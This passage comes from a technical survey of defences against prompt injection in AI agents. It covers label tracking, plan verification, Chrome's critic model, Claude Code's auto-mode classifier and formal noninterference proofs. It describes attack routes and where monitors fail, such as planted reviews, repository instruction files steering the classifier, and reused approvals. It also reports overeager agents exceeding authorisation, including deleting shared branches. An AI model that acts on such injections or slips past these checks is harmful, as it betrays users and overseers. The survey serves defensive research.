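- An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, approves the exact call.
- A registered procedure changes the data, for instance by removing personal details, or a cast supplies a missing label.
- The agent does the reading in a child branch, a disposable copy of the session.

The child branch starts with the parent's label and history, and whatever it reads restricts only the child. The child can answer in a narrow format the parent fixed beforehand, like the yes-or-no answers FIDES requests from its quarantined model. A hijacked child can still answer falsely, so whoever deploys APPA has to decide whether the parent may treat such answers as trusted. The parent and child share the log of effects, so the agent cannot use a branch to send a once-only message twice.

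Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, half of which used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. The agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark. They completed 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows that the researchers designed to exercise APPA's features. Comparable agents without enforcement completed slightly more tasks on Bench-Corp, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 40% of their runs.

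The recovery routes account for much of this utility. On Bench-Corp with Luna, task completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% when the agent could not carry out the suggested remedies. Attacks still failed in both cases. Two set-ups based on FIDES let through 26% to 35% of attacks on Bench-Corp, but this is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because their policies left out the ordering, once-only and exact-recipient rules that the benchmark tests.

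### CaMeLoT: checking the order before anything runs

A CaMeL plan is a program, so much of the order of its calls is visible before it starts, but CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine that records which calls have happened and which arguments are tainted, then uses a standard verification tool to search every path for a violation.

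Their main example is an agent that handles security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. Two of its rules are, in simplified notation:

- AG(*isolate* ⇒ *approval_requested*)
- AG(*open_ticket* ⇒ AF(*resolve* ∨ *escalate*))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "sooner or later on every path". The first rule resembles APPA's prior condition. The second requires something to happen later. Checks on individual calls cannot enforce this, because a plan that opens a ticket and then stops contains no forbidden call.

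If a plan fails, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planning model and prompts it to repair the plan. No tool has run yet, so this feedback contains no tool output that an outsider could use to influence the new plan.

CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a file. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Both completed 42 tasks and both blocked 17, while 22 plans failed to do what the user wanted under either system. Of the remaining 16, nine passed only with CaMeLoT and seven only with CaMeL. Some disagreement is unavoidable because CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted whenever its source is uncertain. It also ignores the conditions on branches, so it may reject a plan because of a path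 that could never occur.

In a second experiment, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans written by hand for the alert-handling agent, and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them. In a third experiment, a model derived the required actions from the user's request and got them exactly right for 85 of the 97 tasks. The experiments show that CaMeLoT finds badly ordered plans, but none of them ran an injection against a working agent, so they don't measure how many attacks it would stop.

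### SPA: labels that last until the next request

An attack can also take effect some time after the attacker's data enters the system. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker chose the account number in the invoice. If the system did not keep a record that the number came from an outsider, the payment on Tuesday would look safe.

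SPA stores the result, its label and a description separately. On Tuesday the planning model sees only the description, which gives the result's format, its meaning and the request that produced it. To use the account number, the plan must include an explicit retrieval step, which restores Monday's label. SPA then checks the whole plan and rejects it if the payment tool requires more trusted data. Unlike CaMeLoT, it doesn't ask the planner to repair a rejected plan, so nobody can use its feedback to adjust a plan until it passes.

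To test this, *SPA* introduces AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests. The model was GPT-5.4 nano.

| What the planner sees of stored results | Label checks | Utility, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and descriptions | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

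The label checks cut utility by almost half, and very few attacks were left for them to stop. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted two successes in runs where SPA had rejected the plan. According to the paper, the benchmark's attacks mostly target tool results within a request, which makes it a weak test of delayed attacks. The Monday-to-Tuesday case therefore remains largely unmeasured.

### The Rule of Two

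Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much coarser rule about what a session has done. Without human approval or another reliable check, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may move from one pair to another during a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided that it loses the ability to communicate outside and does not get it back. This is the same state machine as in the salary example, but it tracks whole categories of activity instead of particular files and recipients. A session with a fresh context starts with an empty record.

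Meta's rule extends Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication by adding the power to change state. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*, but he later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads web pages and fills in forms on arbitrary sites, and an injection could make it submit spam or false reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel said that researchers had already demonstrated attacks with only two of the properties present. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences and as a supplement to other protections.

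### What an attacker can do to the record

An attacker who cannot edit a log can still cause entries in it. In the refund example, anyone can become one of last week's senders by making a small payment. If the rule checked the recipient and the amount separately, the attacker could then receive a refund the size of someone else's payment, so the rule has to match both to the same transaction. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which has operators for "happened earlier" and "has held ever since", does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence of an event, so an e-mail saying that the manager has approved a payment does not count as an approval.

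An outsider can easily block the user's work. In basic FIDES, once the agent reads an outsider's e-mail, the session can no longer make payments. Under the Rule of Two, an agent with access to private mail would need approval to reply to anyone after reading the same e-mail. APPA lets the agent avoid this by reading the e-mail in a child branch and discarding the branch afterwards, but the agent has to open the branch first. If it accepts the restriction instead, the session stays restricted, and each later call that needs more trust requires its own remedy.

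CaMeLoT and SPA avoid this problem by labelling data according to its source before the plan runs. They label the results of a mail search as untrusted even if no attacker has sent an e-mail, so an attacker can't change the label by sending one. However, the label restricts every run, including those without an attack. About 45% of SPA's runs on AgentDojo-MQ stopped at the label check.

An injection may also make the agent stop working. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks, 82% of the attacks their rules missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only diverted the agent. Sapien has the same limit, since it can refuse a call but cannot make an agent continue. CaMeLoT can reject a plan that omits a required step, but it cannot ensure that the step succeeds when the plan runs.

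Once-only rules can fail in two ways. If an injection leads the agent to send the permitted message early, APPA blocks the real one unless an authority can waive the rule. If a tool sends a message but reports an unclear result, the log has no entry and the agent may send the message again. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend that tools detect repeated requests themselves.

Many steps that are each allowed can also add up to harm. One of Xiao and colleagues' example rules caps each refund at $42 but does not prevent ten refunds of $42. ContrAgent can count calls and add up totals, but only within a session. APPA can check a running total of spending if the deployer supplies a trusted component to keep it. CaMeLoT does not model values, so it cannot cap a total. SPA has no totals either, but every call inside a loop inherits the label of the list the loop runs over, so an outsider's list cannot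 cause repeated payments that require trusted data.

Finally, an attacker may use an old approval for a new action. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) found released agent products that applied a person's approval to a materially different action, and showed that checking the exact action against the approved one at the time of use could prevent this. In Xiao and colleagues' refund example, one approval permits any number of later refunds up to the limit, to any account, unless the operator adds further conditions. CaMeLoT's rule about isolating computers is even looser, because it requires only that the agent asked for approval at some point. In the model plan for that task, the agent requests approval and then isolates the computer without using the answer. A request about one computer would also satisfy the rule for another.

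SPA has no approvals to reuse because it rejects any plan that fails. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call, expires when that call runs, and does not carry into or out of a child branch. The approver can still misjudge the call, but APPA limits the damage by fixing in advance what each approver may allow.

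## Can a model judge an action without seeing what prompted it?

Unlike a person approving a call in APPA, a fixed rule cannot judge whether an action makes sense for the task. It can require a refund to match one of last week's transactions, but it cannot determine whether deleting a folder is a reasonable way to "tidy up the project", because that depends on what the user meant. A language model can make such judgements, but Kanwat's attacks on safety guards show the risk of letting the attacker's text reach it. As a compromise, Google and Anthropic have both released systems in which a model judges the action, but the surrounding software withholds the web pages or tool results that may have prompted the action. In the notation *v* = *g*(*F*(*c*)), *F* is still a fixed filter, but *g* is now a model that will sometimes be wrong.

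### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In January 2026, Google launched auto browse, a browser agent that fills in forms, compares prices and puts goods in shopping carts, for paying subscribers in the United States (The Decoder, *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*). The model that plans its actions reads web pages, so injections in adverts or customer reviews can reach it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action after the planner proposes it. The dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design.

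The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and it approves or rejects the action based on whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Suppose the user asks for a T-shirt, and a planted review makes the planner try to change the delivery address on the account. The Critic can reject the change without reading the review, because changing the address is not part of buying a T-shirt. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and makes a new plan. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can hand control back to the user.

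According to Parker, web content therefore cannot poison the Critic directly. Whether it can do so indirectly depends on which fields the metadata include, and Parker does not list them. A site's owner writes the labels on its buttons, and a hijacked planner chooses the text the agent types. If the metadata include either, some of the attacker's words could still reach the Critic.

### Limits on which sites the agent can use

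Because the Critic can make mistakes, Chrome also limits which sites a hijacked planner can reach. Browsers already separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in an address, so that a page from one origin cannot normally read another's data. An agent that moves between sites using the user's logins can get around this separation. Parker's design therefore keeps two sets of origins for each session:

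- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may read.
- Read-writable origins, where it may also click and type.

If the user wants a recipe's ingredients added to a grocery order, the recipe site can be read-only and the grocer's site readable and writable. The agent has no access to the user's bank, so even a hijacked agent cannot open the bank's site. It can send what it has read to the grocer but to no other site. Chrome also hides embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as adverts, so the agent's model never receives their text.

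A gating function decides which origins are relevant, also without receiving untrusted web content. Before the planner can visit a new origin, a variant of the Critic must judge it relevant. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser on its own. Chrome can enforce the sets of origins mechanically, but a model helps decide which origins they include.

Chrome uses a deterministic check to stop a hijacked planner from leaking private data through web addresses. The check restricts addresses generated by the model to known, public ones. An address made up to carry somebody's data would normally be new, so it would fail the check, although the choice between known addresses can still convey a little information.

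Google first released a simpler version, in which Chrome tracked only the read-writable set (Parker, December 2025). Parker does not say whether the agent could therefore act on every site it was allowed to read, or whether the sets did not limit its reading at all. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Google's account from August, Berschadski (2026) describes the Critic as part of auto browse and says that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but does not mention a separate read-only set. In the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, a feature switch controls the check on navigation between origins, but the code does not show whether the switch is on in released browsers. It is therefore unclear whether the full two-set design is in use.

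Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an error rate for the Critic. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how engineers test auto browse on thousands of simulated websites. They can plant injections in text, images and screen-reader labels, and repeat an attack under identical conditions without exposing real accounts.

An origin also indicates only roughly who wrote something. A shop's own text and its customers' reviews usually share one origin, so an agent allowed to use the shop can also read the reviews. *Prismata* (July 2026), a paper on web agents, divides a page's content into four groups: text from the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. A policy model receives only the task and selects the groups the agent needs. Code removes everything else before the agent reads the page, and disables controls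 that the agent may read but not use.

Cancelling a subscription, for example, should require only the developer's content, so the agent can do it without seeing any reviews. If the user asks for the best-reviewed kettle, the agent has to read reviews, and an injection in one of them can still reach it. The method also depends on assigning each part of the page to the right group, which is harder than reading an origin from an address.

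### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions, but users approved 93% of the requests, often without much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a model-based classifier that reviews actions instead of the user.

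Anthropic considered that an agent may follow an attacker's instructions, misunderstand what an action will affect, or be so eager to finish that it exceeds what the user authorised. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code repository. The developers tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, of which they had real examples. They expect it to block the same dangerous actions when an injection causes them.

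Claude Code allows read-only tools and file edits inside the project without running the classifier, since the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool results because they may contain injections, and the agent's own prose because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

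The review has two stages:

1. The classifier answers yes or no in a single token, without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs.
2. If it flags the action, the classifier receives the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

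The first stage keeps routine work fast, and the second reduces false alarms. Anthropic tested both in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
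| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it let through 39 synthetic exfiltration attempts that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate on real overeager actions represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The exfiltration attempts resemble what a hijacked agent might do, but they don't measure how often an injection would hijack the agent.

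In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without authorising it to overwrite the branch's history. Changes to the classifier's prompt did not fix this without doing more harm than good. Anthropic therefore does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

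Withholding the agent's prose and the tool results did not make the classifier less accurate in these tests. It performed worse on the overeager actions when the developers added them, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's explanations more influence. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

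### What the classifier cannot tell

In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains an instruction for the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file and doesn't need it, because nothing the user asked for involves sending the keys there. The same reasoning would stop the Project X assistant from sending private mail to a stranger.

The classifier has more difficulty when the user doesn't specify the target. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may search a shared computing cluster and try to cancel job abc123. The classifier receives the command but not the search result, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. Anthropic's rules block this action because the job might belong to someone else.

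A similar problem arises if the Project X user asks the assistant to write to "my manager". The classifier sees an address but not the directory entry that would confirm whose it is, and an attacker's address could look equally plausible. As in Fan and colleagues' comparison of two messages, the guardrail lacks the facts to distinguish the two calls, so it must either ask the user about both or risk allowing the wrong one.

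The attacker can also reach the classifier through the agent, which still reads the tool results. If an injection in those results hijacks the agent, the attacker can influence the next command it writes. Claude Code removes the agent's description of the command, but the classifier has to read the command itself. An attacker might therefore steer the agent towards an action that resembles the user's request, or influence the text inside the command.

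To reduce this risk, a separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an injection. The probe must read hostile text, so it shares the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in other detectors. If it misses the injection, the classifier may still block the resulting action. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one. That is plausible, but multiplying their failure rates may understate the risk that both fail, because an injected instruction to do something close to the user's task may be harder for both to catch.

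A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach. Auto mode asks the user to step in after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, so a hijacked agent may get several attempts. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that point. Anthropic's current documentation says such a run now continues, but the blocked action does not happen.

Delegation creates another gap because when an agent assigns work to a second agent, the assignment takes the place of the user's message, so an instruction that the user never gave can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, while the original request is still available. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case an injection hijacked that agent. If it finds a problem, the first agent still receives the second agent's report, with a warning attached.

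### A guardrail that looks for evidence

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their July guardrail, ProvenanceGuard, gives a model more context and makes it look for evidence that supports the action. The model works with the user's request *q*, the tool documentation and the history *h*, which includes earlier tool results. It checks three conditions in order:

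1. The tool must suit a step that contributes to the request. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails.
2. The arguments must suit that step, and each one that should come from the context must have support there. For every such argument *p* with value *v*, there must be some evidence *e* in *E*(*q*, *h*) from which *v* follows, where *E*(*q*, *h*) is the set of facts in the request and the history. A rent of $850 a month, for example, supports a payment of $1,700 for two months.
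3. The context must leave only one reasonable action. If a user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so it should ask. ProvenanceGuard hides the proposed action from the model during this check, so that the model does not simply justify what the agent has already chosen.

In the cancelled-job example, a search result listing one job belonging to the user would support cancelling it. If the result lists two, the third check gives the agent a reason to ask which one the user meant. Auto mode's classifier cannot tell these situations apart because it doesn't receive the search result.

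She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models. They compared it with simply asking the same model whether the action was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the user intended. The table shows averages over the models.

| Recorded agent runs | Runs | Result measured | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, mostly underspecified requests | 148 | Judged aligned | 44.3% | 2.1% |
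| Misaligned, office tasks | 62 | Judged aligned | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned | 34 | Interrupted | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful office tasks | 326 | Interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |

ProvenanceGuard was especially good at noticing ambiguous requests. On office tasks with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direct question missed fewer misaligned runs, but ProvenanceGuard interrupted far fewer successful ones. The 34 aligned runs are too few to show whether it really causes more unnecessary interruptions. It also needed an average of 3.6 model calls per case.

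These results provide little evidence about prompt injection, because She and colleagues studied only cases without an attacker. They also use "provenance" to mean that a value has support somewhere in the context, whether or not the source is trustworthy. An account number in a stranger's bill has support in the history, so it could pass the second check. The model would also read the bill, including any instructions planted in it.

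The guardrail also depends on the agent's own account of its plan, which a hijacked agent could write to suit the attacker. It does not check free-text arguments, and it skips read-only tools, although Xu and colleagues found that even a lookup can leak data.

| Input | User Alignment Critic | Auto mode in March 2026 | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent | Stated goal | Full messages | Request |
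| Proposed action | Metadata | Full command or call | Tool and arguments |
| Tool results or web pages | No unfiltered web content | No | Yes, through the history |
| Agent's explanation | Not specified | No | Yes, its plan for the step |

A guardrail could avoid part of this trade-off by giving the model facts about a value's source instead of the text containing the value. For instance, a classifier could use PACT's record of origins to check that the job number came from the cluster's own list, without seeing the list. It could then distinguish a retrieved number from an invented one, but the record would not establish which of several jobs the user meant.

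### Auto mode since August 2026

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In current versions, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Its classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5.

Before the August change, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions to find weaknesses in the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command could destroy. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about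 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Some of the new context is metadata that Claude Code collects itself. For example, before a command that might discard work, it checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can then recognise a destructive command without reading the files or the output of the agent's earlier commands.

The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that often sits in the project's directory. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier ignores its own settings if they are stored in the project, because a downloaded repository could otherwise include rules that allow harmful actions. But a downloaded repository can also include a CLAUDE.md file, whose instructions, according to the guide, steer both the agent and the classifier. An outsider who controls the repository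 may therefore be able to give the classifier instructions without going through a tool result.

Anthropic has made some rules harder to override. The classifier's instructions now separate "soft" denials, which the user can lift by describing the exact action, from "hard" denials, which neither the user's wishes nor an exception can lift. Sending private data to an outside destination is a hard denial, but the classifier still has to recognise the action as exfiltration, so the rule is not a deterministic block. Administrators can set deterministic blocks separately, and Claude Code applies them before it consults the classifier.

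In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. The documentation specifies what the classifier reads when Claude Code sends a separate request, but not what the server-side review reads. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, the safer of the two timeout rules Zhou and colleagues tested.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the competing agent Codex, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review on and 19.03% of the time with full access. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test excluded protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new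 version of its automatic review before Anthropic published the results.

The test provides much more evidence about the Claude models than about the classifier. With permission checks turned off, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and, unlike Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, were not revised against the models in the test.

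Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August an outside researcher, Rehberger, described achieving code execution against Opus 5 in auto mode. By Rehberger's account, each variant tested succeeded in three or four of five runs.

Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss an attack. They have put most of their effort into containment, using sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on network access to restrict what the agent can do even when a reviewer approves the wrong action.

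## What do the proofs guarantee, and what do they assume?

Trajectory Labs' test shows how auto mode handled 720 attacks. A proof can cover every text an attacker might write, but it guarantees only the property it states, and that property differs among the published proofs about agents.

### Three properties and one small program

Suppose the Project X user wants a client to call if the project is running late. The client may not read the user's mailbox, which also contains e-mails from outsiders. The planning model writes this program before the assistant reads any e-mail:

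```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
late   = ask_quarantined_model("Is the project late?", emails)
if late:
    send_email(to=client, body="Please call me")
```

The program has control-flow integrity. An outsider's e-mail can influence whether the last call runs, but it cannot add a fourth call.

Explicit secrecy means that no secret data flows directly to anyone who is not allowed to read it. The program also has this property, since the client receives a fixed sentence and nothing from the mailbox. If the body contained a summary of the e-mails, the program would lose explicit secrecy but keep control-flow integrity.

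Noninterference is more demanding. Changing the secret inputs must not affect what people without access can observe. The program fails this test because the client receives a message only if the project is late, and so learns a fact about the mailbox. The program also fails the corresponding test for integrity, in which changing the untrusted inputs must not affect anything that counts as trusted, because an outsider who lies about a delay can cause the message to go out.

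This order reflects how much influence each property rules out. The properties do not form a strict chain of implication, because control-flow integrity concerns the agent's steps and explicit secrecy concerns the data in those steps.

### Why FIDES settles for explicit secrecy

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove that the label tracking in FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy. They consider one path at a time, meaning one particular sequence of steps, and write *g* for its effect on the stored data. Two data stores are equivalent, written *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, if all their public data match. For every path the agent can take, explicit secrecy requires

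*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ ⟹ *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

The small program has two paths. On one, *g* delivers the fixed sentence to the client, and on the other it delivers nothing. Neither effect depends on what the e-mails contain, so both paths satisfy the definition. The agent's choice of path does depend on the e-mails, but the definition doesn't cover that choice or side channels such as timing and network packet size.

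Costa and colleagues chose this property because they consider noninterference too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that has called any tool that might read secret data can no longer call a tool that might write something public. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for smartphones, accept the same compromise.

In practice, FIDES can be stricter than its theorem guarantees. The basic version applies the label of the whole history to everything the model writes, so the permitted-reader policy would block the message to the client. But the proof does not generally rule out leaks through the choice of calls. Garby and colleagues blur this point in their introduction by crediting FIDES with a noninterference theorem, although their discussion of related work correctly describes its confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy.

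### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for an entire programming language, the LLMbda calculus, which is designed for writing agents and is small enough to reason about mathematically. Its programs can prompt a language model, run code that the model writes, and check labels before using a tool.

Values carry integrity and confidentiality labels that combine much as they do in FIDES. As in SPA, a branch passes its condition's label to everything the program computes inside it. In the small program, the sentence "Please call me" would therefore become untrusted and secret, although its wording never changes, and an e-mail tool that checks for either label would not send it.

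The conversation with the model has its own label, which rises when the program sends it labelled data. The model's reply inherits this label, and if the reply is code, the code runs under it. An injection in an untrusted conversation might make the model write any code, but everything that code produces is untrusted.

An LLMbda program has two operations that keep one bad e-mail from affecting the rest of the program. "Fork" runs part of the program in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy. "Clear" empties a conversation. To create a quarantined model, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy and adds the outsider's e-mail to it. The answer comes back with the label U, while the main conversation stays trusted. FIDES and CaMeL build this separation into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda program can use it wherever a task requires it.

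Tracking individual values also makes noninterference less restrictive than Costa and colleagues feared. Their objection applies most strongly to an agent with a single history, where one secret affects everything that follows. An LLMbda program can fetch a secret into a variable and still send a public message, as long as neither the message nor the decision to send it depends on the secret.

### The guarantee in words and in symbols

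The usual test for noninterference runs a program twice with different secrets and compares the results. This doesn't work directly for agents, because a language model's answers vary at random even when nothing else changes. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the outcomes. Ideally, an observer without access to the secret would see each outcome with the same probability whatever the secret was.

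Some runs never produce an outcome, because the program loops forever or a label check stops it. Whether this happens can depend on the secret, which is the only kind of difference the theorem allows. The property's full name is therefore termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI).

Formally, let *m* be a label that sets the limit of what the observer may see. Take two starting points that differ only in data beyond that limit. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with outcome *q*, counting outcomes as the same if the observer cannot tell them apart. Each set of probabilities adds up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability of not finishing. TIPNI requires that some third set of probabilities ω exists with

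μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

In other words, one could make the two runs look identical just by choosing how the unfinished runs would have ended.

Suppose that with one secret a program answers "yes" 60% of the time, answers "no" 30% of the time and otherwise never finishes. With another secret, the figures are 50% and 40%. Setting ω to 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no" covers both cases and adds up to 100%, so the program passes. If the second secret gave 30% and 60% instead, ω would need to be at least 60% for each answer, which adds up to 120%, so the program would fail.

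The definition also limits how much one run can reveal. If Δ is the statistical distance between the two sets of outcomes and div is the probability of not finishing, then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

Both sides equal 10% in the passing example. For a program that always finishes, the right-hand side is zero, so the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

TIPNI holds for every LLMbda program that doesn't use endorsement, including programs that write and run further code. To prove it, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running a program, which replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as its label exceeds *m*. This version cannot depend on the hidden data, and it reaches each outcome at least as often as the real program does, so it supplies the ω that the definition requires.

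### Endorsement as a visible exception

Some tasks require the agent to treat untrusted data as trusted. For example, an agent that acknowledges incoming mail might put a category derived from the message, such as "general", in the subject line, but its e-mail tool accepts only trusted subjects. In LLMbda, the program can ask a quarantined model for the category, map the answer onto a short fixed list, and then apply an operation called "endorse" to mark the result as trusted. As in FIDES, the fixed list limits the outsider's influence.

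Endorsing data gives up the integrity guarantee for that data. Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee still holds, because an endorsed value keeps its confidentiality label. No matter what an attacker writes or the program endorses, secrets can affect public results only through whether a run finishes.

Code that a hijacked model writes cannot simply endorse its own output, because the code runs under the untrusted conversation's label and LLMbda adds that label back to the result of any endorsement. The danger is in the trusted plan's own endorsements. A reviewer can find each of them in the program's text, but someone still has to decide whether it is reasonable.

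### A proof about the program that runs

A proof about a language may not apply to the software that implements it, because the software may have bugs. Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter and the proofs in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. They also proved that the running interpreter produces outcomes with exactly the probabilities that appear in TIPNI. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its developers have called formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

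The proof does not cover the connection to the language model. Unverified code sends the conversation over the network, and the proof assumes that each reply is a random draw that depends only on that conversation. If a provider's service carried information from one conversation to another, the labels would not track it. The tools are a larger limitation, because all data sources have to be inside the LLMbda program. The bank in the tests was therefore a simulation written in the same language, and the theorem does not cover a connection to a live bank.

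### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Writing exact rules for LLMbda helped Garby and colleagues find flaws in CaMeL. The first flaw occurs when the program skips a branch. Suppose a public variable may change in a branch whose condition depends on a secret. If the branch runs, CaMeL labels the variable secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Later code can then treat this value as public. Computer scientists described this problem in the 1970s.

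LLMbda avoids it by stopping a program that tries to write to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. Stopping the program can itself reveal one bit, a kind of leak that TIPNI permits.

The second gap arises after such a stop, when an ordinary Python loop outside the tracked interpreter prompts the model for another attempt. Whether the policy blocked the CaMeL program may depend on a secret, but the new attempt starts without any label. A leak of one bit per run would be tolerable, but over many runs the loop can release a whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which limits the problem but provides no formal guarantee.

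LLMbda runs its retry loop inside the language, so the theorem applies to all the attempts together. Restarting the interpreter from an outside loop could recreate the problem.

Neither gap is easy for an outsider to exploit, because the plan would need a suitable structure and CaMeL's planning model writes the plan before it reads the outsider's text. However, the gaps do mean that a value CaMeL labels public may still depend on secrets.

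### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent written in LLMbda that first tests its plan on artificial data. During this test, it can safely read every error message and repair the plan before running it on the simulated bank.

Randori was tested on AgentDojo's Banking suite with three models. Every pair of user task and injected goal was run three times on each model, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on GPT-5.2 and both with the same pair. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's plan endorsed the file, so the labels could not stop the payment.

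The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | Not tested | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | Not tested | 37.5 |

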